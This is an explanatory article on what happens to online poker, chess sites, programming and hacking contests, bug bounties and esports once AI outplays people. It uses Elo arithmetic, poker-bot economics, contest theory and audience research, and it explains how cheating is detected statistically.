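# Markets and Institutions Built on Human Skill Parity After AI Surpasses It

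## What do these markets and institutions sell, and when did machines overtake the people in them?

People pay, play or compete in online poker rooms, chess sites, programming contests and bug bounties on the understanding that the others taking part are also people and aren't hopelessly better than they are. Poker is the clearest example. Someone deposits fifty dollars at an online poker room and joins a table with five strangers. The operator keeps a small share of each pot, known as the rake, and has no stake in who wins the rest. Whatever the newcomer wins comes from the other five players. They don't have to be exactly as good as she is, but she needs them to be close enough that she wins on some evenings and would win on more if she played better.

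That condition is skill parity, meaning that participants are close enough in ability for the outcome to be uncertain and for effort to matter. Parity between people was always rough. Poker has professionals and chess has grandmasters, so operators sorted people into stake levels, rating bands and amateur divisions. In money games, players partly sorted themselves, because a professional has little reason to spend an evening playing for pennies. A program costs almost nothing to run, so it can play in the penny games too, in as many seats as its owner chooses.

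### Four products

A newcomer at a poker table is buying a fair bet. She knows she may lose, and over time she probably will, but she accepts the odds as she understands them. Cash-game apps sell the same thing on a phone. Strangers each pay an entry fee to play the same deal of solitaire or the same puzzle board, and the best score wins the pot after the operator takes a cut.

Chess sites mostly sell a pastime. No money changes hands between the players, and the pleasure comes from a close game. When enough people want to watch, the pastime becomes a spectacle. Esports, or professional video-game competitions, mainly sell that spectacle, and sponsors and game publishers pay for them.

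Programming contests rank entrants on how well they solve algorithmic problems under time pressure. Employers and universities can use these rankings as evidence of a person's skill, but only to the extent that the results reflect the entrant's own work. Capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests produce similar evidence by having teams break into deliberately flawed programs to recover hidden strings called flags.

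The remaining product is a solved problem. A company with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws, wants to know about the flaws. Organisers of public puzzles, who post an undeciphered text or a protein to fold and invite anyone to try, want the solution. Parity matters less obviously here, because the organiser sets prizes and decides how many staff will read the answers on the assumption that each answer takes a skilled person many hours.

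Proof of personhood covers any method of showing that an account belongs to a real and unique human being. Unlike the rest, it sells evidence of being human rather than evidence of skill, and its customers are often the other institutions.

| Institution | Main product | Also sells | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online poker | Fair bet | Pastime, spectacle | Players, through the rake |
| Cash-game apps | Fair bet | Pastime | Players, through entry fees |
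| Online chess | Pastime | Spectacle, evidence of skill | Subscribers and advertisers |
| Esports | Spectacle | Pastime, evidence of skill | Sponsors, publishers, spectators |
| Programming contests | Evidence of skill | Pastime | Sponsors, often employers |
| Hacking contests | Evidence of skill | Pastime | Sponsors, often security firms |
| Bug bounties | Solved problem | Evidence of skill | The company with the flaw |
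| Public puzzles | Solved problem | Pastime | The organiser or a donor |
| Proof of personhood | Evidence of being human | | Sites that need human users |

Most rows hold more than one product, and a superior machine harms some more than others. A bounty sponsor may be delighted that a program found the flaw, but a poker player who learns that a program took her fifty dollars will feel cheated, even though the cards fell fairly. Hacking contests combine different products in a single event. In *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, Shapira (2026), a security researcher who plays in these contests, attributes much of their appeal to the hours spent on wrong hypotheses and the moment when a strange clue makes sense. An automated solver can deliver the flag without that experience, and whether this is a loss depends on which product the player came for.

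### Ratings, and the arithmetic of a mismatch

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from results. The best-known system bears the name of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, and chess federations, chess sites and many video games use it or a close relative. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than the player's, the player's expected score is

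1/(1+10^(D/400))

with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player 200 points behind expects 0.24, and one 400 points behind expects 0.09. At 800 points the formula gives 1/(1+100), or about 1%, which means one win or two draws in a hundred games. That is roughly the distance between the best human chess players, at a little over 2,800, and the top engines, the programs that find very strong moves, at around 3,600. (The engines' figure comes from games among engines, so the gap is only approximate.)

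The formula also quantifies the part of the definition about effort. Suppose a year of study adds 100 points to someone's strength. Their expected score rises from 50% to 64% against an opponent who used to be equally strong. Against an opponent who used to be 800 points ahead, it rises from 1.0% to 1.7%, a gain about eighteen times smaller.

After each game, the system adjusts a player's rating by K × (result − expected score), where K is a constant, often 20. Sites then pair people with similar ratings, which creates parity within a very uneven crowd. Someone secretly using a program gets mismatched opponents until the account's rating catches up with the program's strength. With K at 20, a win over an equally rated opponent earns 10 points. An account that starts at 1,500 and uses a program of strength 3,000 needs about 150 wins to reach its proper level, and most of those 150 opponents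 have no chance. Chess sites adjust new accounts' ratings faster, which shortens the climb, but a cheat who sometimes loses on purpose can stay among weak players indefinitely.

Poker has no public rating of this sort. The equivalent is a player's average winnings over many thousands of hands, because luck hides the skill gap in any one session. A casual player up against a much stronger one has evenings that each look ordinary, while their balance keeps shrinking.

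### When programs passed the best people

The dates below use the usual test, a machine's win over the best available people under conditions both sides accepted. The last column uses a lower bar, an inexpensive program that can beat the ordinary participant.

| Field | Programs pass the best people | Event behind the date | Contested? | Cheap programs can beat ordinary participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
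| Backgammon | Late 1990s to 2000s | No single match | Yes | 1990s |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | Yes, until 2005–06 | 1990s on home computers, 2009 on a phone |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | No | Early 2010s; at full strength, about 2018 |
| Poker | 2017 with two players, 2019 with six | Libratus, then Pluribus, beat professionals | Only for untested formats | About 2010, at low stakes |
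| Video games | 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the world champions at Dota 2 | Yes: a restricted version of one game | Late 1990s, as aiming cheats |
| Programming contests | 2025–26 | OpenAI systems at the ICPC and AtCoder finals | Only as to the year | 2024–25 |
| Hacking contests | 2026, for easy and medium events | AI agents fill the top places at BSidesSF | Yes, for the hardest events | 2025–26 |

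There is no clear date when machines overtook people at backgammon, because nobody staged a decisive match. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, played just below the best humans in 1993. In 1998 it lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points, a margin that dice alone could produce. Players came to defer to the programs. The standard measure of a human player's skill today is how much they lose per decision compared with the choice of eXtreme Gammon, a program released in 2009.

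Deep Blue won its famous chess match in 1997, but the match conditions drew complaints, and three matches between people and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in ties. Programs on ordinary desktop computers won clearly in 2005 and in 2006, when they beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Nobody has organised a major match since.

The two newest rows are the most likely to go out of date. The 2026 results are strong evidence that machines have overtaken the best humans in competitive programming. The AtCoder World Tour Finals has two divisions, one for open-ended optimisation and one for exact solutions, each with about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's entry in the optimisation division. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won both divisions (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding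 competition*, Understanding AI, 2026). It scored 8,300 points in the exact division, against 4,300 for the best human (*OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, The Decoder, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes another company's system, based on Nemotron models, that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school pupils. It worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, and the top human scored 498.27. Machines arguably overtook people in 2025, when an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC final for university teams, enough to have won the contest.

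Results in hacking contests are more mixed. In November 2025, a contest called NeuroGrid gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams using AI. One human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). A few months later, at BSidesSF 2026 in San Francisco, an AI agent took first place among 688 teams, as Shapira recounts, although 16 teams reached the same maximum score. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the top ten had automated the whole process and that speed broke the ties. BSidesSF was of easy to medium difficulty. At the hardest contests, agents working alone still could not solve most challenges, Include Security wrote in April 2026.

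In July 2026, an AI agent came 18th in the general division at the finals of Codegate, a large Korean hacking contest, according to 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026). The teams ahead of it were not all unaided humans, since the article credits the winning team with a strategy of combining several AI models. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents finished seventh of 11 in a network defense contest, behind teams of eight college students.

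Both results are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 models. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. People don't compete against the models there, so the result doesn't give a date for the table, but it makes it doubtful that people will stay ahead in the hardest contests for long.

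### Why the last column matters more

The date a program first beat a champion hardly matters to an ordinary participant. Deep Blue was a single IBM supercomputer, so an online chess player in the summer of 1997 had no chance of meeting it, but had a fair chance of meeting someone who was copying moves from a program bought in a shop. In every row of the table, cheap programs could beat ordinary participants before any program had clearly passed the best people, or at about the same time.

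The Elo formula explains why machines threatened casual players before the elite. A casual player rated 1,500 has an expected score of about 1% against a program rated 2,300, which is far below champion level. Against a program rated 3,000, her expected score falls to about 0.02%. Nearly all the harm to her therefore comes from the weaker program. The extra strength matters to elite players, who could beat the weaker program. For them, the more important date in chess may be August 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4, a program of grandmaster strength running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

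Price also matters, relative to the stakes. The Japanese company Sakana AI spent $1,300 on computing when its agent won an online AtCoder optimisation contest against 804 people. That is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for someone competing for a large sum or a job offer. Include Security's player at BSidesSF used a $100-a-month subscription in a contest with a first prize of $1,500. It solved almost every challenge with a one-line instruction but was too slow to finish in the top ten.

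The time that operators have to prepare has also shrunk. Twelve years separate Deep Blue's victory from the phone in Buenos Aires. In Go, about two years passed between AlphaGo's win and free programs of similar strength. The model inside OpenAI's 2026 AtCoder system was comparable to GPT-5.6, which went on public release that same week, as The Decoder noted. (The contest system also had extra software for spending more computing power on each problem, so subscribers did not get quite the same thing.)

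The change quickly reached players well below the top. An Include Security author who played BSidesSF alone finished fifth in 2025, and estimated that the same effort without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes a hacking competition where players began to solve slow challenges quickly and beginners turned up in categories that had mostly defeated them before. It identifies AI help as the most plausible main cause. By 2026 some entrants had pointed AI agents at the competition's own systems, and the logs recorded wrong flags arriving faster than anyone could type them.

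## Why can a few hidden machines drive human players out of a market?

A program that beats ordinary participants can do a lot of damage even if it fills only a few seats. At a poker table, a single bot (a program posing as a human player) increases the losses of everyone who usually loses. In a contest for a prize, one entrant with very low costs can leave the others with almost no reason to try. In competitions meant to prove skill, a few machine-made top scores can outnumber those people earned honestly. The amounts in the worked examples below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

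### One bot at a poker table

Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Suppose an online table has six players, each paying 5 big blinds per 100 hands in rake. Two are professionals who each net 5 after rake. The other four are recreational players, who play for enjoyment and usually lose over time. Their losses cover the table's 30 in rake and the professionals' 10 in profit, so they lose 40 in total, or 10 each.

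Now a bot that nets 10 replaces one of the four. The rake is still 30 and the winners, including the bot, take 20, so the three remaining losing players must cover 50, or about 16.7 each. Their losses rise by two thirds because they now pay for both the bot's 10 and the 10 that the departed player used to lose.

Even a bot that only broke even after rake would raise the other players' losses from 10 to 13.3. Any newcomer who loses less than the player they replace increases the others' losses. A competent human can do this too, but only a bot can do it in hundreds of seats at once.

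Suppose the big blind is ten cents and the table deals 75 hands an hour. A recreational player's $50 deposit used to last about 67 hours and now lasts 40, a loss of about 17 big blinds per 100 hands. Say the three recreational players who remain will tolerate losses of up to 15, 20 and 30 big blinds per 100 hands. The first leaves, which raises the losses of the other two, so the second leaves and then the third.

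| At the table | Rake | Winners' profit | Loss per recreational player | Hours that $50 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 professionals, 4 recreational players | 30 | 10 | 10 | 67 |
| 2 professionals, 1 bot, 3 recreational players | 30 | 20 | 16.7 | 40 |
| 2 professionals, 1 bot, 2 recreational players | 25 | 20 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 2 professionals, 1 bot, 1 recreational player | 20 | 20 | 40 | 17 |

When the last recreational player leaves, the three remaining winners can only win money from each other while paying rake, so they leave too. This would not have happened if the fourth recreational player had left and the seat had stayed empty, because the other three would have lost 11.7 each and stayed.

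The bottom rows of the table are exaggerated, because winners can't keep up their profits as the losing players leave. If each recreational player's loss instead stays at 16.7 however many remain, the combined profit of the two professionals and the bot falls from 20 to 8.3 after the first exit, and to a loss of 3.3 after the second. The game still ends, but the professionals now have a reason to leave first. A steady supply of newcomers can keep the game going, but since each deposit lasts 40% less time, the room needs two thirds more deposits to keep the same number of seats filled.

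The operator still collects 30 per 100 hands from a full table because bots pay rake too, so it can't rely on revenue for early warning that bots are driving people out.

### Lemons

If bots were labeled, players would pick another table. Hidden bots also hurt the tables they haven't joined, because players can't tell which tables are free of them. The standard explanation comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the example of used cars. Only the owner knows whether a car is good or a lemon, so buyers offer one price for all cars, based on average quality. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, so they don't sell. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

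In Akerlof's example, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. With every car on sale, the average quality is 1 and buyers will pay 1.5. But at that price the owners of cars with quality above 1.5 withdraw, the average drops to 0.75, and buyers will pay only 1.125. Each further round cuts the price by another quarter, so no cars sell at any price, although every one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Economists call this adverse selection, in which hidden differences in quality drive the more desirable participants out of a market.

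In poker, the hidden quality is how much a player can expect to lose to an opponent. If half of a room's tables contain a bot and nobody can tell which, a recreational player expects to lose about 13 big blinds per 100 hands, averaged over the room. A player willing to lose at most 12 will quit, even if none of the tables she played at had a bot.

Akerlof's other main example, medical insurance, may be the closer match. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out, the remaining customers are sicker on average, and premiums have to rise again. The loss rate in poker works like a premium, and each recreational player who quits raises it for those who remain. Akerlof also argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives away, as well as what cheats take. In the poker example, the lost business could easily be the larger cost. The bot's owner gains 10 big blinds per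 100 hands, but the table closes, though all four recreational players had been happy with it.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways markets counter this problem. A poker room could refund players who lost to a bot, build a reputation for policing its tables, or check identities before anyone sits down. The first two only work if the room can catch bots. In the ten-cent game, a bot earns $1 per 100 hands. If a ban costs its owner $50 in lost deposit and a new identity, the room has to catch the bot within 5,000 hands on average to make running it unprofitable. A bot playing ten tables at once plays that many hands in under seven hours.

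Promising work on detecting bots can end before it is put into use. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a project in which a few consultants and in-house experts looked for poker bots using betting statistics, connection details and the timing of clicks. The early results were good, but the project ended before it was finished because nobody could predict how well the final system would perform.

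### Matchmaking, and players who don't mind losing

Rating-based pairing moves most chess cheats away from casual players. Poker rooms mostly lack it, but it would protect recreational poker players too. At a table of six equally skilled people, each loses only 5 in rake, half of what the recreational player loses in the original example. Losing on purpose to stay among weak players would also be less attractive than in chess, because it costs the bot's owner money. But the professionals would lose 5 each as well, so they would have no reason to play.

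The poker example also depends on how much losing people will accept. Recreational poker players already accept that they will lose, and players of other games often like a hard opponent. *Beliefs That Entertain* (Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 study of online chess, which found that enjoyment peaked against opponents about 250 Elo points stronger. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 19% in such a game.

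Gandhi and colleagues studied 2.8 million matches of League of Legends, a team video game, to see whether players started another match within the hour. Winners were most likely to play on when their chance of winning had been 57% at the start. Losers had no such ideal starting chance, but a suspenseful match made them more likely to continue.

One result measures enjoyment and the other measures continued play, and neither suggests that people want only an even chance. But 19% is far above the 1% that a casual player can expect against a decent chess program, so a taste for being the underdog protects a market only against modest mismatches.

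### Prize contests

In a contest for a fixed prize, the losers don't fund the winner, and the sponsor may be happy to see a machine enter. The usual model is the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. An entrant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort, as if each unit of effort bought a lottery ticket. Let the prize be V, let the human and the machine put in efforts x_h and x_m, and let each unit of effort cost them c_h and c_m. The human's expected profit is

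V × x_h/(x_h + x_m) − c_h × x_h

She adds effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when V × x_m/(x_h + x_m)² = c_h. The machine's owner stops when V × x_h/(x_h + x_m)² = c_m. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that x_m/x_h = c_h/c_m, so the human wins with probability

p = c_m/(c_h + c_m)

Adding the two conditions gives a total effort of V/(c_h + c_m). Substituting both results into the profit formula gives the human an expected profit of V × p². Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the general version for any number of entrants.

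If a unit of effort costs a person 1 and a machine 0.01, the person's chance of winning falls from 50% against another person to about 1% against the machine. Total effort rises from 0.5V to 0.99V, where V is the prize. The table shows these results for a prize of $10,000, along with two variations.

| Entrants | The person's chance | The person's expected profit | Total effort (one unit costs a person $1) |
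|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 50% each | $2,500 each | 5,000 |
| One person, one machine | 1% | $0.98 | 9,901 |
| One machine alone | | | 0 |
| One person, two machines | 0% | $0 | 500,000 |

In the second row, the sponsor gets nearly twice as much effort for the same money. That is a good result if the sponsor only wants output, but a bad one if the goal is for people to take part, because the person's own effort drops from 2,500 units to 98.

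That gain is easily lost, though. Corchón models entry as a choice between the contest and some other activity, and almost anything else a person could do with her time is worth more than 98 cents. Once she leaves, the machine wins without doing any work, as a lone entrant does in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The sponsor then needs a second machine, and against two machines the person should make no effort at all. By Corchón's condition, the weakest of three entrants makes an effort only if her unit cost is below the sum of the other two entrants' unit costs. Hers is 1, and the machines' add up to only 0.02.

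The sponsor's gain also shrinks in a larger field. Eleven people already produce a total effort of 0.91V. Replacing one of them with a machine raises this only to about 1.0V, while the machine takes 99% of the chances of winning. Thach and colleagues explain why a platform might still care about total effort: losing entries can be useful too, for instance when a client combines several machine-learning models into a better one. They also measure regret, meaning how much better off an entrant would have been in another contest, and note that platforms risk losing the people with the most of it. (More entries also mean more to read, which has become a serious problem for bug bounties.)

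Whether output rises at all depends on how the contest picks its winner. The Tullock model leaves room for luck, which suits a logo competition with an unpredictable judge. A programming contest, where the higher score wins, is closer to an all-pay auction, in which everyone bears the cost of their effort and the largest effort wins for certain. *Contest effort*, by Mealem and Nitzan, gives formulas for both kinds of contest when entrants value the prize differently. An entrant whose effort costs a hundredth as much behaves like one who values the prize a hundred times as highly, so the formulas also cover a contest between a person and a machine. Expected total effort in the all-pay contest falls from V, the value of the prize, between two people to about 0.5V between a person and a machine, because the machine only has to outdo a rival who has mostly stopped trying. A sponsor with exact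 scoring may therefore lose both the people and the output, at least until a second machine enters.

People in laboratory contests typically spend more than these formulas predict. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found a median excess of 72% over the equilibrium amount. One proposed explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. Human entrants may therefore keep competing for longer than a 98-cent profit would justify, especially in contests they enter partly for fun.

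People's beliefs about an opponent also matter. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated those beliefs from the opponent's actual play. Their 1,395 participants played 30 rounds of a live auction for 100 points, in which both bidders paid their final bid but only the higher bidder won. Some faced people and others faced AI agents. Everything they read about their opponent was true, though often incomplete.

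With the actual opponent held fixed, telling people that they were or might be facing a human raised the median price by 6.7 points. Telling them that the opponent was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. The plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect. Vague suspicion may therefore have little effect, while the belief that a strong machine is playing makes people bid less. Bidding less was not bad for the bidders, because this kind of auction tempts people to pay more than the prize is worth, but it would reduce the income of an operator who earns a share of every bid.

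Contest theory has only begun to deal with contests in which competing takes almost no effort. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research-funding proposals that observers link to AI, and leaves the design of contests under those conditions to future research.

### When a top score stops meaning much

In a hypothetical online programming test with 100,000 entrants, 2% use an AI system that always reaches the top score, while one in 1,000 honest entrants reaches it. The 98,000 honest entrants produce 98 top scores and the 2,000 AI users produce 2,000, so only about 5% of the top scores are honest. If just one entrant in 1,000 used the AI system, about half of the top scores would still be dishonest.

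The honest 98 have lost no money, but they have lost the credit for their scores because an employer can't tell them from the other 2,000. Everyone with a top score now shares the reward for being good, which is Akerlof's problem again. Some honest people will stop entering, and others will start using AI because employers treat them as if they had anyway. If AI use reaches 10%, the honest share of top scores falls below 1%.

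In the theory of signalling that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work, a result reveals ability only if able people can produce it more easily than others. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) applies this idea to contests with AI. Contestants divide their time between creative effort, which pays off more for people with greater ability, and mechanistic effort, which works equally well for everyone and which AI makes more productive. When AI is weak, able contestants score higher through creative effort. When AI is strong enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort, a high score takes everyone the same effort, and the ranking no longer reveals ability.

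Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from nearly 1,500 scripts submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of mechanistic ones, and they scored roughly 4% higher. These competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they support only the first half of the theory, and the collapse remains a prediction. Qiu and colleagues recommend tests with a large creative component, which assumes that AI can't supply the creativity. That may be true for some kinds of work, but it looks doubtful for programming contests, now that an OpenAI system has beaten every finalist in both divisions of AtCoder's world championship.

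Detection helps, but it has to be very good. If organisers catch 90% of the AI users, 200 remain alongside the 98 honest top scorers, so only a third of top scores are honest. Catching 99% raises that share to 83%. Detectors also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of honest entrants would accuse 980 of them if the organisers ran it on everybody, but only about one if they ran it on just the top scores. Checking only top scores is an easy improvement, but it misses anyone who uses AI and deliberately stops slightly short of the top.

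Ratings don't help here. In a contest that people enter to impress employers, a high rating is what the cheat came for.

### Do audiences want an uncertain result?

Because spectators don't play, a mismatch only deprives them of the excitement of not knowing who will win. Economists have argued since the 1950s that this uncertainty is a large part of what spectators pay for, and leagues have used the idea to justify salary caps and revenue sharing. The evidence is much weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Contest Outcome Uncertainty and Fan Decisions* (Collins and Humphreys, 2022) collected more than 500 estimates from 97 papers and found no consensus. If anything, the results leaned slightly the other way.

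*Do Sports Fans Really Value Uncertainty of Outcome?* found that attendance at English Premier League matches fell as the result became less certain. Most people in a stadium support the home team, and the finding suggests that they would rather watch it beat a weak opponent. In 1,234 Champions League matches, Wills, Addesa and Tacon found no significant link between uncertainty and attendance, but a clear one between attendance and the quality of the teams. *Outcome uncertainty and the demand for women's football*, by Buraimo, Farnell and colleagues, examined leagues with many one-sided games and found that uncertainty made no difference to crowds in England or France and some difference in Germany.

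The best evidence that uncertainty about the result raises attendance comes from *Consuming Contests* (Ferguson and Lakhani, 2023), which used injuries in the Australian Football League. Injuries change how evenly two teams are matched for reasons that have little to do with the fixture's popularity, so they give better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of matches. A one-standard-deviation increase in uncertainty raised attendance by 11.2%, and Ferguson and Lakhani argue that earlier studies may have badly underestimated the effect. The study covers only one league, but its method is better than most, which is a reason not to dismiss the hypothesis.

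Results are more consistent once a match is under way. *Unscripted Drama* (Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues, 2020) used minute-by-minute television audiences for Premier League football and found that viewers respond to surprise and to suspense, the expectation that the next few minutes could change the outcome. *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design* (Simonov, Ursu and Zheng, 2022) studied online broadcasts of tournaments in Counter-Strike, a shooting game. A one-standard-deviation rise in a round's suspense made a viewer 0.27 percentage points less likely to leave but had no detectable effect on whether people tuned in.

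These audiences were watching people play people, so the studies can't show what happens when one side has a 1% chance of winning. *Suspense and Surprise in European Football* (Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson, 2025) includes simulations of extreme mismatches, in which suspense is low whenever one team is overwhelmingly stronger. A match between a person and a far stronger program would therefore have little suspense, and would have to attract viewers with something else.

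## Why did online chess grow after engines became unbeatable?

Programs had clearly passed the best players by 2006, and online chess has since had the biggest boom in its history. Chess had looked like the first of these markets that machines would ruin, and any player can now cheat, because the strongest program is free and runs on a phone.

### Free engines and a growing crowd

The strongest engine is Stockfish, an open-source program rated far above any person. Even on cheap phones, engines are now better than the best human, according to *Chess_db* (2026). Chess has still surged in popularity since 2020.

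The table shows membership of Chess.com, the largest chess site. The last two rows are Chess.com's own figures, from *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). The earlier figures come from *How AI Transformed Chess*, a page on a personal website, and are best treated as rough.

| Date | Members (millions) | New members a year since the row above (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | |
| 2014 | 10 | about 2 |
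| 2017 | 20 | about 3 |
| June 2020 | 35 | about 5 |
| December 2022 | 100 | 26 |
| February 2026 | 250 | 47 |

Chess.com's membership total includes everyone who ever opened an account, so daily use is a better measure of the site's popularity. In the first quarter of 2026, an average of 9.7 million people used Chess.com each day, 17.7% more than a year earlier, according to the company's *The Board Report* (2026). That is under 4% of the membership. Banned players who return under new names can't explain much of the growth, because Chess.com closes about 400,000 accounts a month for cheating and abuse, while roughly 5 million new ones open.

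### What caused the boom?

The pandemic may explain part of the growth, which took off in 2020, when people were stuck at home. The Queen's Gambit, a Netflix drama about a fictional chess prodigy, came out that October, too close to the lockdowns for membership totals to separate their effects. Lockdowns and the series can't explain all of the growth, because new members joined almost twice as fast after December 2022 as during the two and a half years before it. If they were the only causes, the pace should have dropped.

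Streaming fits the later growth better because streaming never stopped. ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) credits Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster, with helping to bring about the online boom through teaching videos and livestreams. Chess.com's own account also lists later events, including a rise in Indian players in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion. But a company's list of its own highlights is weak evidence of cause, and the growth probably came from each wave of newcomers bringing in friends.

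Most of these newcomers came to play. Broadcasts of Chess.com's events drew 3.9 million hours of viewing in the first quarter of 2026, which is about 24 minutes for each daily user over three months. Readership of the site's news fell by 61.8% on the year while daily use was rising. (These figures leave out streamers' own channels, which may be where much of the audience is.)

Online chess had always been played without money at stake, so the absence of money can't have started the 2020 boom, but it does explain why cheating didn't stop it. A chess player who meets an engine loses a few minutes and perhaps ten rating points, whereas a poker player who meets a bot loses part of her deposit. The chess player's lower rating also means her next opponent will be slightly easier, and the operator can give back the lost points at no cost.

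Engines didn't trigger the boom. A phone program could beat grandmasters in 2009, but Chess.com grew only modestly over the next decade. Engines did give people who started playing online in 2020 plenty to do.

### Engines as teachers, commentators and opponents

After a game on Lichess, a free non-profit site, either player can have the engine Stockfish analyze it. The program shows how much each move changed the chances of winning and what the best move would have been. Broadcasters use the same evaluations to show who is ahead, so a beginner can tell when a grandmaster has blundered. Viewers of other contests respond to suspense, and the engine lets chess viewers feel it even if they couldn't judge the position themselves.

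Engines also serve as practice opponents. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) found 129 bots on Lichess in September 2022 and more than a million rated games between them and people. Lichess labels its bots, so players aren't deceived. Making a bot pleasant to play is harder. The usual method is to limit how far ahead a strong engine looks, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) showed that an engine weakened this way may win as often as a club player without choosing a club player's moves. Chess.com is working on bots that play more like people, according to *State of Chess*, its account of a March 2026 broadcast.

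It isn't entirely clear whether all this makes people better at chess. The most encouraging evidence comes from early chess computers. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared tournament results in Western Europe, where the machines went on sale in 1977, with those of Soviet players, who got them only after 1989. It estimated that access added about 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 50% to 51.6%. The effect on users was probably larger, because the comparison counts everyone in a region, including people who never bought a chess computer.

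The players who gained were weaker than the best machine then on sale, and they gained more where there were fewer tournaments to practise in. But players with access to computers were worse at punishing an opponent's blunders, presumably because the computers they practised against seldom made any.

Riedl and Bogert found more discouraging results when they followed 52,000 Lichess players through their first 50 games against bots. Players asked for engine feedback after 21% of wins but only 11% of losses, even though only feedback on losses was associated with later improvement. After they corrected for more motivated players asking for more feedback, its average effect on learning was zero. The correction relies on debatable proxies for motivation, such as the strength of the opponents a player picks, so the true effect may not be exactly zero.

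I don't think the two studies conflict.

In the 1980s, a chess computer gave people in small towns an opponent they otherwise lacked. Lichess players already have millions of opponents, as well as free puzzles and videos, so one more source of advice adds less than the chess computer did.

Engine advice is also hard to use, because engines often recommend lines that most players can't follow, as *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested a remedy in 600 games by 20 people. Players rated under 2,000 won significantly more often with help from a program that took into account how people play than with Stockfish's advice. There was no difference at the highest ratings.

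AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017, and top players then changed their style, according to research cited in *Diversifying AI* (2023). Professional play also changed in Go. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 professional moves and found that their quality rose after a superhuman program appeared, most of all early in the game.

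Engine analysis may have made play less varied. Riedl and Bogert studied 42 updates to Lichess, 24 of which changed the analysis feature. The range of openings played on the site narrowed by 0.14 standard deviations in the 15 days after those 24 updates, but widened after the other 18. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of surveyed experts agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. This doesn't seem to have put off casual players, who mostly leave the memorised openings after a few moves.

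### How to catch a cheat from the moves alone

Strong players and engines often choose the same move, so one brilliant game is weak evidence of cheating. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known method for measuring when a player's agreement with an engine is suspicious. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes its two stages, a quick screening and a full test.

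Screening starts from the player's rating. Someone rated about 2,100 picks Stockfish's first choice on about 50% of moves. The range is fairly narrow, from 39% at a rating of 1,400 to 61% at 2,800, partly because about a fifth of positions have an obvious best move. The software then counts how many of the player's moves match Stockfish's first choice, normally from the ninth move onwards, since the first few moves often come from memory.

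The z-score is the gap between actual and expected engine matches, divided by the standard deviation. Matching the engine behaves much like flipping a fair coin, so over 100 moves our 2,100 player should match about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. If she matches 65 times, her z-score is (65 − 50)/5 = 3. An honest player scores that high about once in 741 tries.

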